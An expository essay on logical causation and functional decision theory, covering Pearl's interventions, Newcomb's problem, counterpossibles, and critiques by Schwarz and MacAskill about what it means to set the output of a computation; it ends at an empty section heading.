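# Logical causation and interventions on the outputs of computations

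## Background: causal models, predictors and uncertainty about mathematics

Logical causation is a proposed kind of dependence in which other facts depend on a mathematical fact, much as a fire depends on the dropped match that caused it. Suppose a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both add 6288 and 1048. Both show 7336, and neither machine influences the other. It is natural to say that both displays depend on the sum. Taking this seriously raises the question of what the displays would have shown if the sum had been different, even though it could not have been.

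The puzzle matters in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed in *Functional Decision Theory* that an agent should treat its choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function, its decision function, and pick the output with the best consequences. To compare two outputs, the agent must imagine the function returning each one on the same input, although the function can return only one. The obvious tool comes from the study of cause and effect, where the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others have worked out what it means to set one quantity and see what follows.

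### Seeing a value and setting it

A causal model consists of variables, arrows and equations. A variable is anything that can take different values, such as the air pressure or whether it rains. An arrow from one variable to another marks the first as a direct cause of the second, and no chain of arrows may lead back to where it started. A variable is upstream of all the variables that its arrows lead to, directly or through other variables, and they are downstream of it. Each variable has a structural equation that computes its value from its direct causes, usually with random noise that represents everything the model leaves out.

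Take a barometer, the air pressure around it and the weather. Arrows run from the pressure to the needle and from the pressure to the storm, and none runs between needle and storm. The equations are:

- Pressure is low with probability 0.2, and otherwise normal.
- Needle = Pressure (the barometer is perfect).
- A storm follows with probability 0.8 if Pressure is low, and 0.1 if it is normal.

Someone who sees a low reading on the barometer should expect a storm with probability 0.8, because the needle always matches the pressure. If she instead pushes the needle down by hand, the reading carries no information about the weather. The pressure is still low with probability 0.2, so the probability of a storm stays at 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24.

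Pearl's notation distinguishes the two cases. P(storm | needle = low) is the probability of a storm given that one has seen a low reading, and P(storm | do(needle = low)) is its probability given that one has set the reading to low. To apply the "do", one replaces the equation Needle = Pressure with Needle = low, leaves every other equation unchanged and recomputes the other variables. In the drawing, this edit deletes the arrow into the needle, which is why people call it graph surgery.

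Makhija (2026), in *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator*, proved that these two descriptions give the same dependency graph. Replacing the equation and then working out what still depends on what has the same result as drawing the dependencies first and then cutting the arrows. The graph shows which variable was set but not its value, so do(needle = low) and do(needle = normal) have identical graphs. Specifying an intervention completely therefore requires equations as well as arrows. Makhija also proved in general that an intervention can change an outcome only if it targets the outcome itself or something upstream of it. In the barometer example, the needle is neither, so setting it leaves the storm as likely as it was.

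The difference between seeing and setting is also the reason for randomised trials. Smokers get lung cancer more often than non-smokers, but the statistician Ronald Fisher and other critics of the claim that smoking causes it argued that a hidden factor, perhaps a gene, might cause both the craving and the disease. Nielsen's *If correlation doesn't imply causation, then what does?* describes an experiment that would address this objection by splitting a large group at random, forcing one half to smoke and forcing the other half not to. Because the gene would then have no effect on who smokes, a difference in cancer rates between the halves must come from the cigarettes.

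### When one equation can change alone

All of this assumes that we can remove the needle's equation and keep the storm's, which is a substantive assumption about the system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, each equation in Pearl's account represents a distinct mechanism, and the mechanisms are "autonomous", meaning that one can disrupt any of them without disrupting the others. *Causality and Generalizability* (2021) also calls this assumption modularity. In the simplest case, where X produces Y, it means that manipulating X from outside does not change the mechanism by which X produces Y.

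A finger on the needle plausibly meets the condition, but other manipulations may not. Giving patients an ineffective drug may still speed their recovery because they expect to get better. The manipulation then affects the outcome through a path missing from the model. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, stress that causal modelling tools are powerful only when the world conforms to their assumptions.

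A structural equation also differs from an ordinary one in specifying the direction of dependence, which the algebra alone does not contain. Since the barometer is perfect, needle and pressure always agree, and one could rewrite the storm's equation with the needle in place of the pressure, so that a storm has probability 0.8 if the needle is low and 0.1 if it is normal. No one could distinguish the rewritten model from the original using records of past weather, however long. But if someone pushes the needle down, the rewritten model gives a storm probability of 0.8 and the original gives 0.24. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a more general example of two systems of linear equations that have the same solutions but imply different results for an intervention. For physical systems, at least, one can find the direction of dependence by experiment, in this case by pushing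 the needle and observing the weather.

### Predictors and three decision theories

An agent's own act can also be a variable in a causal model, and the agent then has to decide whether to treat it as observed or as set by an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of Cheryl, who has a potassium deficiency on one day in five and cannot tell when. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9. On other days each probability is 0.1. Eating the banana does not affect whether she gets a migraine.

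If Cheryl treats eating a banana as evidence about her condition, her chance of a migraine is about 0.65 if she eats one and 0.12 if she does not. If she treats it as an intervention, the chance is 0.26 either way. Suppose a banana has a utility of 1 for her and a migraine has a utility of −20. With the evidential probabilities, the expected utility is about −12 for eating and about −2.4 for abstaining, so she should not eat the banana. With the interventional probabilities, it is −4.2 for eating and −5.2 for abstaining, so she should eat it. Many people find the advice to eat it plainly better, since the banana is harmless.

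The choice is harder when an accurate predictor has already acted on a prediction of it. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in 1969, an agent may take both of two boxes or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. She made her prediction and left before the agent chooses.

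Three decision theories put three different questions to the agent:

- Evidential decision theory asks which act would be the best news to hear that one had done.
- Causal decision theory asks which physical act would cause the best outcome.
- Functional decision theory asks which output of one's decision function would lead to the best outcome.

The evidential theorist says the agent should take only box B, because doing so is strong evidence that it is full. If the predictor is 99% accurate whichever choice the agent makes, the expected payoff is $990,000 for taking only box B and $11,000 for taking both. The causal theorist says the agent should take both boxes. The predictor has already filled box B or left it empty, the agent's choice cannot change that, and either way both boxes together hold $1,000 more than box B alone. But the predictor usually predicts this choice and leaves box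 B empty, so an agent who takes both usually gets only $1,000.

The functional theorist agrees that no physical act reaches back to the prediction. But the predictor made her prediction by modelling the agent's reasoning, so in effect she computed the same function that the agent is now computing. When the agent imagines that function returning "take only box B", it should also imagine a matching prediction, and so it takes only box B. The functional theorist does not treat every correlation this way. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a case with the same structure as Cheryl's, in which an arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, and they agree with causal decision theory about it. The lesion does not model anyone's reasoning, so it would be the same even if the agent's reasoning reached a different conclusion.

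Causal decision theorists reply that Newcomb's predictor pays people for being irrational, so her payments prove nothing about rationality. That dispute need not be settled here. Functional decision theory faces a prior difficulty because the agent's question is about mathematics.

### Sums that nobody has worked out

What a function returns on a given input is a logical fact, meaning a truth of logic or mathematics, such as 6288 + 1048 = 7336. An agent that is still deliberating does not yet know this fact about its own decision function, even if it knows everything needed to derive it. Uncertainty about things that follow from what one already knows is called logical uncertainty.

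A long addition shows how uncertainty about mathematics behaves. A person writes down two random forty-digit numbers and wonders whether the twentieth digit of their sum, counting from the right, is a 7. The numbers and the rules of addition determine the answer, but before doing any of the sum, she would reasonably put the chance at about one in ten. She then looks at the twentieth column and finds a 3 and a 4. The digit is 7 if nothing carries over from the column to the right and 8 if something does. A carry is about as likely as not, so the chance of a 7 is now about one half. The next column to the right contains a 9 and a 5, which must produce a carry, so the digit is 8 and the chance of a 7 is zero. She had both numbers from the start, so her probabilities changed only because she did part of the calculation.

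Standard probability theory does not allow this. It gives every tautology probability 1 and every contradiction probability 0, and it requires certainty about whatever follows from things one is certain of. By those rules, she should have ruled out the 7 as soon as she knew the two numbers. People evidently can reason without following these rules. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the twin prime conjecture, the unproved claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if it were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction.

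Once the sum is done and its twentieth digit turns out not to be a 7, we can still say, "If the twentieth digit had been a 7, a calculator adding the same two numbers would have shown a 7 there." This is a counterpossible, a conditional whose "if" clause could not have been true. It sounds right, but "If the twentieth digit had been a 7, the calculator would have caught fire" sounds wrong.

The best-known theory of such conditionals, due to the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, cannot distinguish the two. On this theory, a conditional is true if its "then" clause holds in the possible worlds most like ours in which its "if" clause holds. When the "if" clause is impossible, there are no such worlds, and the conditional counts as true whatever follows the "then". That would be useless for an agent in Newcomb's problem. Suppose its decision function in fact returns "take both boxes".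 Then "if it had returned 'take only box B', the box would have been full" counts as true, but so does the same sentence with "empty" in place of "full".

Logical uncertainty does not fill the gap by itself either. A person who is still unsure of the twentieth digit can ask what she would believe if she learned that it was a 7. She would conclude, among other things, that nothing had carried over from the column to its right, and would revise her beliefs about that column. She would be updating on evidence, as she would on seeing the needle, whereas the functional decision theorist wants an intervention on the digit, the mathematical counterpart of pushing the needle.

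Causal models look promising here because they don't require a search for possible worlds. To suppose that the needle had read low, one replaces an equation, which can be done whether or not the needle could ordinarily have read low. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal models, a conditional in this framework becomes trivially true when its "if" clause gives one variable two values at once. Setting a digit to 7 gives the digit only one value, so a conditional that begins this way is not trivially true for that reason.

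Whether that is enough depends on how much one demands of an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulability describes a permissive notion, on which one may set a variable to any value, whether or not anything could bring that about. Nothing in this notion obviously rules out do(digit = 7). The entry also describes a stricter notion, on which an intervention must at least be possible in the sense that some coherent theory describes it and what would happen next. On that notion, we would still need a theory of addition in which 3 and 4 and a carry make 7. Lange and Kording hold that a causal model should serve a limited agent's purposes and need not describe the world as it is. This would seem to favour the permissive notion, although they have physical objects in mind, not sums.

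To model an intervention, even a permissive reader has to know which equation to remove. In the long addition, the twentieth digit equals 7 plus the carry, and it is equally correct that the carry equals the digit minus 7. The first equation puts the carry upstream of the digit, and the second puts it downstream. We can't find out which is right by physically moving part of a sum, as we could with a needle. This leaves open whether mathematical facts can have a place in a causal model at all, with some upstream of others, so that an agent could set one and read off the rest.

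## What functional decision theory asks for and leaves unspecified

One argument for including mathematical facts in a causal model concerns prediction and does not depend on intervening on them. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, imagines two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, that will both multiply 678 by 987 at five o'clock on Tuesday. They are too far apart for a signal to pass between them in time. An observer visits both beforehand, inspects every transistor and becomes confident that both calculators will multiply the numbers correctly. She does not do the multiplication, but a trustworthy source tells her that the answer is either 669186 or 669168. She gives each answer a probability of one half.

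An ordinary causal model gives the wrong predictions. Such models obey the Markov condition: once we know a variable's direct causes, only its downstream effects can give us more information about it. Dice satisfy this condition. Suppose someone on Earth rolls a die and sends the number in sealed envelopes to two places, where a person at each rolls another die and adds the two numbers. The totals are correlated, but anyone who has read the number in the envelope learns nothing about one total from the other.

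The observer of the calculators has inspected everything there is to inspect, and she still expects the displays to match. If she treated them as independent, she would give a probability of 0.25 to Mongolia showing 669186 while Neptune shows 669168. She would then value a ticket that pays $100 in that case at $25, although it can pay only if a machine fails. She would also refuse to pay $2 for a ticket that returns $2.10 if Mongolia shows 669186 or Neptune shows 669168, because she would value it at about $1.58. But if the machines work, one of those two things must happen, so she would be turning down a certain profit of $0.10.

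Yudkowsky's remedy is to add a variable for the result of 678 × 987, with an arrow to each display. This is a logical node, a variable whose value is a logical fact. The observer can learn its value only through a physical process that she believes tracks it, such as a third calculator or her own calculation on paper. Each display now has two direct causes, the product and the state of the machine, so a stray cosmic ray can still make one display wrong. The model also correctly implies that tampering with the display in Mongolia would not change the one on Neptune. An arrow from the Mongolian display to the one on Neptune would also make them agree, but it would wrongly imply that tampering with the first changes the second.

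The argument depends on the observer's limited reasoning, because someone who knew every consequence of her beliefs would not be uncertain about the product and would have no use for the node. Yudkowsky therefore claims only that uncertainty about the product behaves like uncertainty about a cause, not that the multiplication exists somewhere in space and physically affects the displays. His claim justifies including a logical node in a graph used for prediction, but the bets do not support the further step of setting that node to 669168 and working out the rest of the graph from it.

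### The agent's own choice as a node

Timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of functional decision theory, takes the further step for an agent's choice. In his example, Andy is a mind running on a computer. At seven in the morning an experimenter copies him, puts the copy through Newcomb's problem, and fills box B or leaves it empty depending on what the copy chooses. At eight the original Andy makes his own choice. Barring a hardware fault, the two runs must give the same output, just as the calculators must. Yudkowsky therefore draws a node for the output of Andy's computation, with one arrow to the copy's choice and another to Andy's.

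A causal decision theorist in Andy's position would set only the physical act at eight o'clock and leave the copy's choice as it was. Yudkowsky objects that this means imagining a world in which one computation gives two different answers, and that the theorist can see the inconsistency while imagining it. Yudkowsky's own method also involves imagining something impossible, because the computation returns an output that it does not actually return. But all faithful copies return the same imagined output, so Andy sees no contradiction as long as he does not know the actual one.

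*Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* gives the resulting rule as a single formula. For each available act A, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability that it would occur if "this computation" yielded A, and adds up the results. It then chooses the act with the highest total. "This computation" is the formula the agent is evaluating. To find the probabilities, the agent severs the formula's output from its initial conditions and sets the output to A. Causal decision theory instead cuts the link between the physical act and the agent's source code. The predictor examined an earlier version of that code, so this cut also removes any connection between the act and the contents of box B.

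Yudkowsky acknowledges that his paper gives no rule for assigning probabilities to the results of computations, and says that for the moment "ask a human mathematician" will do. He also thinks that Bayesian networks, the kind of graph he uses, are poorly suited to uncertainty about proofs. In a chain of causes from A through B and C to D, each step usually involves some chance, so someone who knows A can still learn about D by looking at B. But in a chain of implications, knowing that A is true establishes that B, C and D are true, so looking at B adds nothing.

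A predictor who does not run an exact copy of Andy is harder to model. She may have a shortcut that provably gives Andy's answer, much as Gauss could sum the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one by one. Her computation and Andy's can then share a node. If her method is only usually right, they need separate nodes, which must be connected for her prediction to carry information about his choice. Yudkowsky draws an arrow from Andy's computation to the prediction, arguing that changing a parameter in Andy's program would change the prediction, while changing the prediction would not affect Andy's behaviour. He calls this reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc". It also relies on considering a different program, whereas Andy needs to know what would follow if his actual program returned a different answer.

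### From the causal equation to the functional one

Yudkowsky and Soares state the later theory in equations, which makes it easier to see exactly what is missing. Their equation 3 defines causal decision theory:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a in 𝒜 of E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

P is a probability distribution that represents the agent's beliefs, G is a graph of causes, and x is what she has observed. 𝒜 is the set of available acts, and a is one of them. ACT is the variable for what her body does, OBS is the variable for her observations, and V is the utility of the outcome. E is the expected value, an average weighted by probability, and "argmax" means the act that makes this average highest. The agent applies "do" to each possible act in turn and compares the expected utilities.

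A functional decision theorist's P also contains variables for the outputs of mathematical functions. One might stand for 6288 + 1048, with most of its probability on 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares would like an operator called "true" that takes any logical sentence and revises P to represent a scenario in which the sentence holds. P(Riemann | true(not TPC)) would then be the agent's probability that the Riemann hypothesis would hold if the twin prime conjecture were false. She could choose the act a that maximises E(V | true(FDT(P, x) = a)), without needing a graph. But they concede that "it's not clear how to define a true operator".

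They mention another hope, which is to condition on logical sentences in the way that one conditions on evidence. This would give an evidential version of the theory. It would require probabilities conditional on false logical sentences, such as the sentence that the agent's function returns an output it does not in fact return, and they had no formal definition of these either. They therefore take the structure of dependence as an input and reuse Pearl's operator, which gives equation 4:

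FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a in 𝒜 of E(V | do("FDT(P, G, x)" = a))

The quoted expression on the right names a variable in the agent's model, which represents what the theory's procedure returns when it receives P, G and x. The expression on the left is the answer the agent gets by doing the calculation. Unlike in equation 3, she sets a logical fact instead of a physical one. The observation x has also moved into the function's input, which matters in problems where she can see what the predictor did.

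G must now show more than causes. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function. They count causal dependence as a special case. For example, a scribe who writes down what the calculator in Paris shows would write something different if the display were different. They do not count coincidences, such as the calculators in Paris and Tokyo both being pink, because a green one in Paris would not make the other green. An agent who imagines a different output is supposed to change all and only the things that subjunctively depend on it. This is a demanding standard, and their definition applies most clearly to exact copies. A predictor who is right 99% of the time does not quite compute the agent's function, and Yudkowsky and Soares say only that the predictor's errors weaken the dependence.

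The equation also refers to itself, since the agent's model contains a variable whose name mentions the model. Yudkowsky and Soares call this harmless. The agent can have a variable for the function's output without knowing its value, just as one can write "678 × 987" without multiplying. Stephen Kleene proved a theorem that shows how to build data structures that contain accurate representations of themselves, and programs that print their own source code are a familiar example. There is also no endless regress, because the agent never has to run the function inside the imagined scenario and instead substitutes *a* for its output. This seems right, but it explains only how the variable can have such a name and does not help decide which arrows should leave it.

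### Newcomb's problem worked through

Yudkowsky and Soares apply equation 4 to Newcomb's problem with an agent called Fiona. In her graph, the node for her decision function's output has an arrow to her act and another to the prediction. The prediction determines whether box B is full, and her act and the contents of the box together determine her payoff. A separate chance variable makes the prediction accurate with probability 0.99, whatever the function returns. Fiona makes two calculations:

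- She sets the output to "take only box B". Box B is then full with probability 0.99, and her expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- She sets the output to "take both boxes". Box B is then full with probability 0.01, and her expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

Her function therefore returns "take only box B". The paper prints $999,000 for an evidential agent who takes one box, but its probabilities give $990,000 for her too.

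Carl, who follows equation 3, has the same beliefs about the predictor but intervenes on his physical act. No arrow leads from the act to the box, so the probability that box B is full is the same in both of his calculations, and he takes both boxes.

Fiona can follow this reasoning, so she is almost certain that she will take only box B. An evidential agent who was completely certain of this could not evaluate taking both boxes, because she would have to condition on an event with probability zero. Fiona can evaluate taking both boxes however unlikely it is, because she replaces the value of the node instead of conditioning on it.

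The predictor's accuracy alone does not justify the arrow from Fiona's node to the prediction. Suppose the predictor guesses "both boxes" for everyone, and 99% of people take both. She is right 99% of the time, but her guess does not depend on anyone's reasoning, so there should be no arrow and Fiona should take both boxes. To justify the arrow, we also need to know that the predictor models the agent, which the person who made up the problem can stipulate. Equation 4 computes a choice from a graph, but whoever draws the graph has already decided whether the prediction depends on the agent's reasoning.

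### Whether the difficulty is only technical

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that equation 4 has weaker foundations than equation 3. Pearl has explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but no one had done the same for subjunctive dependence when they wrote. They call this "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of their theory, and they are unsure whether Pearl's framework can solve it satisfactorily.

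The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed their paper for a philosophy journal and later published his objections on his blog. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he complains that they never explain how to compute the probability of an outcome supposing that a mathematical function returns something it does not, and he says the details of the theory are therefore missing.

Yudkowsky and Soares argued that the difficulty is "technical rather than philosophical". One of their reasons is that mathematicians easily handle open questions such as the twin prime conjecture. They also argued that the agent does not need a general theory of counterpossibles, only answers to questions such as how a certain predictor's prediction would change, and that people are fairly good at noticing when someone is predicting them and taking this into account.

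The appeal to mathematicians may hurt the theory more than it helps. In a proof by contradiction, a mathematician might suppose that there is a largest prime and accept everything she can derive from this, including a contradiction. Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Schwarz points out that if Fiona reasoned this way from the supposition that her function returns "take both boxes", she could conclude that box B would be empty, that it would contain a million and that it would contain a round square.

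Reasoning about an open conjecture avoids this only because no one has yet found the contradiction. Yudkowsky observed that we can reason coherently about Fermat's last theorem being false as long as we do not know that it is true. Once we have a proof, the same supposition leads to a visible contradiction. The comparison with open conjectures suits an agent too limited to foresee its own choice. Fiona is closer to the mathematician who has the proof, since she can work out that she will take only box B.

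A better defence of equation 4 is that surgery differs from derivation. Someone who applies "do" to a graph recomputes the downstream nodes and draws no other conclusions, so a contradiction cannot spread to everything else. This also helps with another of Schwarz's objections, that the agent's revised probabilities would be incoherent because she would presumably still be certain of the axioms of arithmetic, which entail that the supposition is false. In the earlier long addition, suppose she sets the digit to 7 in the column that contains a 3, a 4 and a carry of 1. These four values are acceptable as a list, and become incoherent only if she goes on to add 3, 4 and 1.

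Yudkowsky and Soares compare such imagined scenarios to notes on scratch paper, which need not represent very much, so they might accept that the agent doesn't do the sum. However, they claim that their theory satisfies a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives expected utility maximisation from conditions on an agent's preferences and beliefs. Schwarz replies that Joyce's theorem assumes coherent probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares would have to show that coherence over the variables in the graph is enough.

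Even if this defence succeeds, the agent must draw all its conclusions from the arrows in the graph, and mathematicians' practice does not supply those arrows. As with the digit and the carry in the long addition, a proof that two statements are equivalent does not show which one is upstream. People's skill at handling predictors does not establish that they intervene on logical facts either, since they may often be relying on ordinary causal knowledge, such as the knowledge that a friend has watched them make similar choices before. Their judgements are still useful as test cases for a proposed graph.

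### When the decision has parents

In Fiona's graph, as in the graph for the two calculators, arrows leave the logical node but none enter it. Setting a variable that has no direct causes, or parents, does not cut anything. The result is the same as that of learning its value, provided that the value had some probability to begin with:

E(V | do(output = a)) = E(V | output = a)

In Yudkowsky and Soares's graph of Newcomb's problem, the answer comes from including the right node and drawing the right arrows out of it, so the problem hardly tests surgery on mathematical facts.

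The task is harder when computations depend on one another and the agent has to cut a node out of the middle of the graph. The formula in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* already involves such a node, because the formula's output depends on its initial conditions. Without the cut, an agent that supposed it took both boxes might infer that taking both was the better choice, perhaps because box A contained more money than it had thought. The cut blocks this inference and leaves the amounts unchanged.

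Other computations may share the decision's parents. Suppose that Fiona's function must multiply 678 by 987 before returning an answer, and that a calculator in the next room multiplies the same numbers. The predictor also multiplies them, then applies a rule of thumb about how someone like Fiona responds to the result. When Fiona sets her decision, she cuts the arrow from the product to her decision, so the calculator should still show 669186. Whether the prediction changes depends on how we draw the graph. If the arrow into the prediction comes from her decision, the prediction changes with it, and she has a reason to take only box B. If the arrow comes directly from the product, the prediction stays the same, and she should take both boxes. As long as her decision follows from the product, both graphs can give the same probabilities to everything anyone could observe.

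A similar question arises about the outputs of one function on different inputs. Suppose functional decision theory recommends one act in the problem an agent faces and a different act in another problem. Schwarz asks whether the agent, when she imagines the theory giving a different recommendation in her own problem, can assume that its recommendation in the other problem stays the same. If she can't, the theory will sometimes recommend an act because of the benefits of choosing something else in the other problem. In a graph, the two recommendations would be separate logical nodes, and the answer would depend on how arrows connect them and which arrows the agent cuts.

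To specify an intervention on a logical fact completely, one would have to state:

- which logical fact the agent sets. In equation 4 this is the output of her decision function, although one might choose her act or her program as the target instead.
- which logical and physical facts are upstream and downstream of it. Equation 4 takes this information from G and does not explain how to obtain it.
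- which arrows the agent cuts when she sets it. Pearl's rule is to cut all the arrows that lead into the node, but this can only be as good as the arrows in G.
- how she updates the facts downstream, and which inferences she must not make along the way. Otherwise she may rederive the true output and end up with a contradiction.
- what probabilities she gives to logical facts before she intervenes, and to the facts downstream for each possible setting. These must include settings that the function could never return.

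## Choosing what to intervene on: the act, the program or the function

In Equation 4, the agent sets the output of her decision function, but she could instead set something more concrete. Yudkowsky and Soares use Charles Peirce's distinction between types and tokens to contrast their functional decision theory with causal decision theory. A sentence that uses the word "the" twice contains two tokens of one type. A causal decision theorist intervenes on the token "my action is a", and a functional decision theorist intervenes on the type. However, a single act is a token of many types. When a robot presses a button, the press results from one run of its processor, and also from a program that other machines may run, a method that other programs may follow and a function that other methods may compute. Anyone who specifies the intervention must pick one of these, and the choice can reverse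 the agent's decision.

### Five targets and two twins

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, who sit in separate rooms and each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000, and if both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, she receives $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

Suppose the player is a robot called Ada, who may face either of two opponents. Bea runs an exact copy of Ada's source code on another machine. Cleo runs code that a different team wrote without seeing Ada's, but it returns the same output as Ada's on every input. Ada knows all this. She could imagine setting at least five things:

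| What Ada sets | What changes with it | Does Bea's choice change? | Does Cleo's choice change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bodily act: her arm presses "defect" | The effects of the press | No | No |
| One running process: the result her processor reaches this time | The press and anything else the processor controls, such as a log file | No | No |
| The source code: what this program text returns | Every machine that runs a copy of the text | Yes | No |
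| The algorithm: what this step-by-step method returns | Every program that follows the method, in any programming language | Yes | Only if her code follows the same steps |
| The function: the output that goes with this input | Everything that computes the function, by any method | Yes | Yes |

If her opponent's choice stays fixed, Ada earns $1,000 more by defecting, whether her opponent cooperates or defects. If her opponent's choice changes with hers, she earns $1,000,000 by cooperating and $1,000 by defecting. An agent who sets the source code should therefore cooperate with Bea and defect against Cleo, even though Bea and Cleo would behave identically in every situation.

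Yudkowsky and Soares want Ada to cooperate with both. They think calculators can depend on the same sum even if their designs differ, or if humans and aliens invented them independently on opposite sides of the universe. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) likewise treat all implementations of the same mathematical function as having the same result, even in counterfactuals.

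This makes the function the official target, but a function is harder to specify than a program text. In mathematics, a function is often just a pairing of inputs with outputs. On this view, a table of sums that gives 7337 for 6288 + 1048 is the table of a different function, not the addition table with one entry changed. To suppose that her function returns something else, Ada must identify it by a description that doesn't specify the output, such as "what this procedure returns on input x". Her code and Cleo's supply different descriptions, and it may take a proof to show that they describe the same function. Kocurek (2024), in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, also represents decision algorithms as functions, but he notes that some purposes may require distinguishing between algorithms that share the same inputs and outputs.

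Agreement has to hold over a range of inputs, including many that will never arise, because agreement on the present input alone could be a coincidence, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't want coincidences to count. If Ada cooperates, for example, a machine whose only button is labeled "cooperate" agrees with her on that input. Yudkowsky and Soares do not say how wide the range should be.

They also leave open how similar two inputs must be. Schwarz objects that functional decision theory has an agent suppose something about everyone who follows the theory, not only about herself. In his example, a man deciding whether to have children knows that having them would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended having no children, the man might never have existed, and he would rather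 exist miserably than not at all. The theory therefore tells him to have children, and he ends up worse off than a causal decision theorist would.

The name of the variable in equation 4 includes the agent's beliefs and observations. The father surely had different beliefs, so one could reply that his choice was the value of a different variable. But if every detail of the input has to match, Ada can no longer count on Bea once their rooms have different numbers on the door. Equation 4 is not a usable specification because it doesn't specify which details to ignore.

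### What makes a machine compute one function and not another

Intervening on the function also requires there to be a fact about which physical systems compute it. On the simplest account of implementation, a system carries out a computation if we can pair its physical states with the computation's states so that the physical states occur in the order the computation specifies. Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that this condition is far too easy to meet.

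A rock lying in the sun can be described as going through the same states as a computation that goes through A, B, A, B. The rock's exact physical state keeps changing and never repeats, so during the computation it goes through four states, r1 to r4. If A is defined as "r1 or r3" and B as "r2 or r4", the rock has gone through A, B, A, B. The philosopher John Searle similarly argued that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules had the same structure as the program. If Putnam and Searle were right about what implementation is, every rock would compute Ada's decision function, and she would have to imagine different rocks whenever she imagined a different output.

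David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that the pairing must also cover what the system would have done in other circumstances. A calculator that shows 7 for 4 + 3 would have shown 9 if someone had pressed 4 + 5, but nothing ensures that a slightly warmer rock would still have gone from a state that counts as A to one that counts as B. He found this condition not quite enough, because a system with a reliable clock and a dial can meet it for simple computations that take no input. He therefore also required the computation's state to have several parts, each with its own physical counterpart.

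Chalmers's condition is a good answer to the rock objection, but it relies on physical interventions. To test whether a calculator meets the condition, we press other keys or change the voltage in a register. We learn what the machine does with different inputs and internal states, not what it would do if the function had a different output for the same input. The test also takes the actual function for granted. We call the machine an adder because it would show 9 for 4 + 5, and if it showed 10, we would conclude that it was broken or was computing something else.

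### MacAskill's calculators

Chalmers's condition also leaves some choice about how to interpret a machine's states. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it puts a minus sign in front of its answer exactly when the ordinary one does not. If the sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator computes the negative of the sum, so the two machines run different algorithms. If the foreigners write positive numbers with a minus sign, the machines run the same algorithm in different notations. MacAskill thinks there is no further fact about which interpretation is right. If he is right, it is indeterminate whether Newcomb's predictor runs the agent's algorithm, and so whether the agent should take one box or two.

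A commenter on MacAskill's post replied that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that the states of each can be translated into those of the other, and that this is enough. If the predictor's simulation answers in French, the agent can still compare the case where the outputs are "one box" and "une boîte" with the case where they are "two boxes" and "deux boîtes". This seems to deal with the signs, since if 6288 + 1048 were 7337, the foreign calculator would show −7337 whether its minus sign is a matter of notation or a real negation. But this assumes that changing a sum also changes its negative, which requires an arrow between two mathematical facts. MacAskill anticipates this when he says that the same problem would affect any account of how one algorithm's output depends on a different algorithm's.

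Suppose an electronic gate's output voltage is high if both input voltages are high, and otherwise low. If high stands for 1 and low for 0, the gate computes AND, which returns 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high stands for 0 and low for 1, the same gate computes OR, which returns 0 only when both inputs are 0. Both interpretations fit every physical measurement because they describe the same voltages. Now suppose both inputs are high and AND returns 0 for 1 and 1. Under the first interpretation, the gate's output should now be low. Under the second, the gate is computing OR of 0 and 0, so its output stays high unless OR depends on AND. Drawing a causal arrow from AND to OR gives the same answer under both interpretations, but no measurement of the gate shows that the arrow should be there.

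MacAskill also worries that most accounts of computation allow one process to run many algorithms at once. If some process in the US economy happened to have the same structure as the agent's algorithm, the agent would have to imagine a different economy whenever she imagined a different choice. Chalmers's condition limits this problem, because an economy that matched the algorithm on only one occasion would not count as running it. If the economy would match the algorithm on every input, it would be another implementation, and a functional decision theorist could reasonably take it into account, as she does with Cleo.

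Abram Demski, who works on this family of decision theories, conceded in reply to MacAskill that unwanted implementations are one of the main obstacles to a satisfying account. He added that even apart from decision theory, he needs facts about which computations are running, for instance to say whether an organism is suffering. Functional decision theorists are therefore not alone in needing such facts, but they still lack them. Demski also suggested that dependence between logical facts might be subjective, as a Bayesian's probabilities are. The agent would then not have to meet MacAskill's demand for objectivity by discovering a uniquely correct interpretation, but someone building an agent would still have to choose an interpretation for it.

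### What causal abstraction adds

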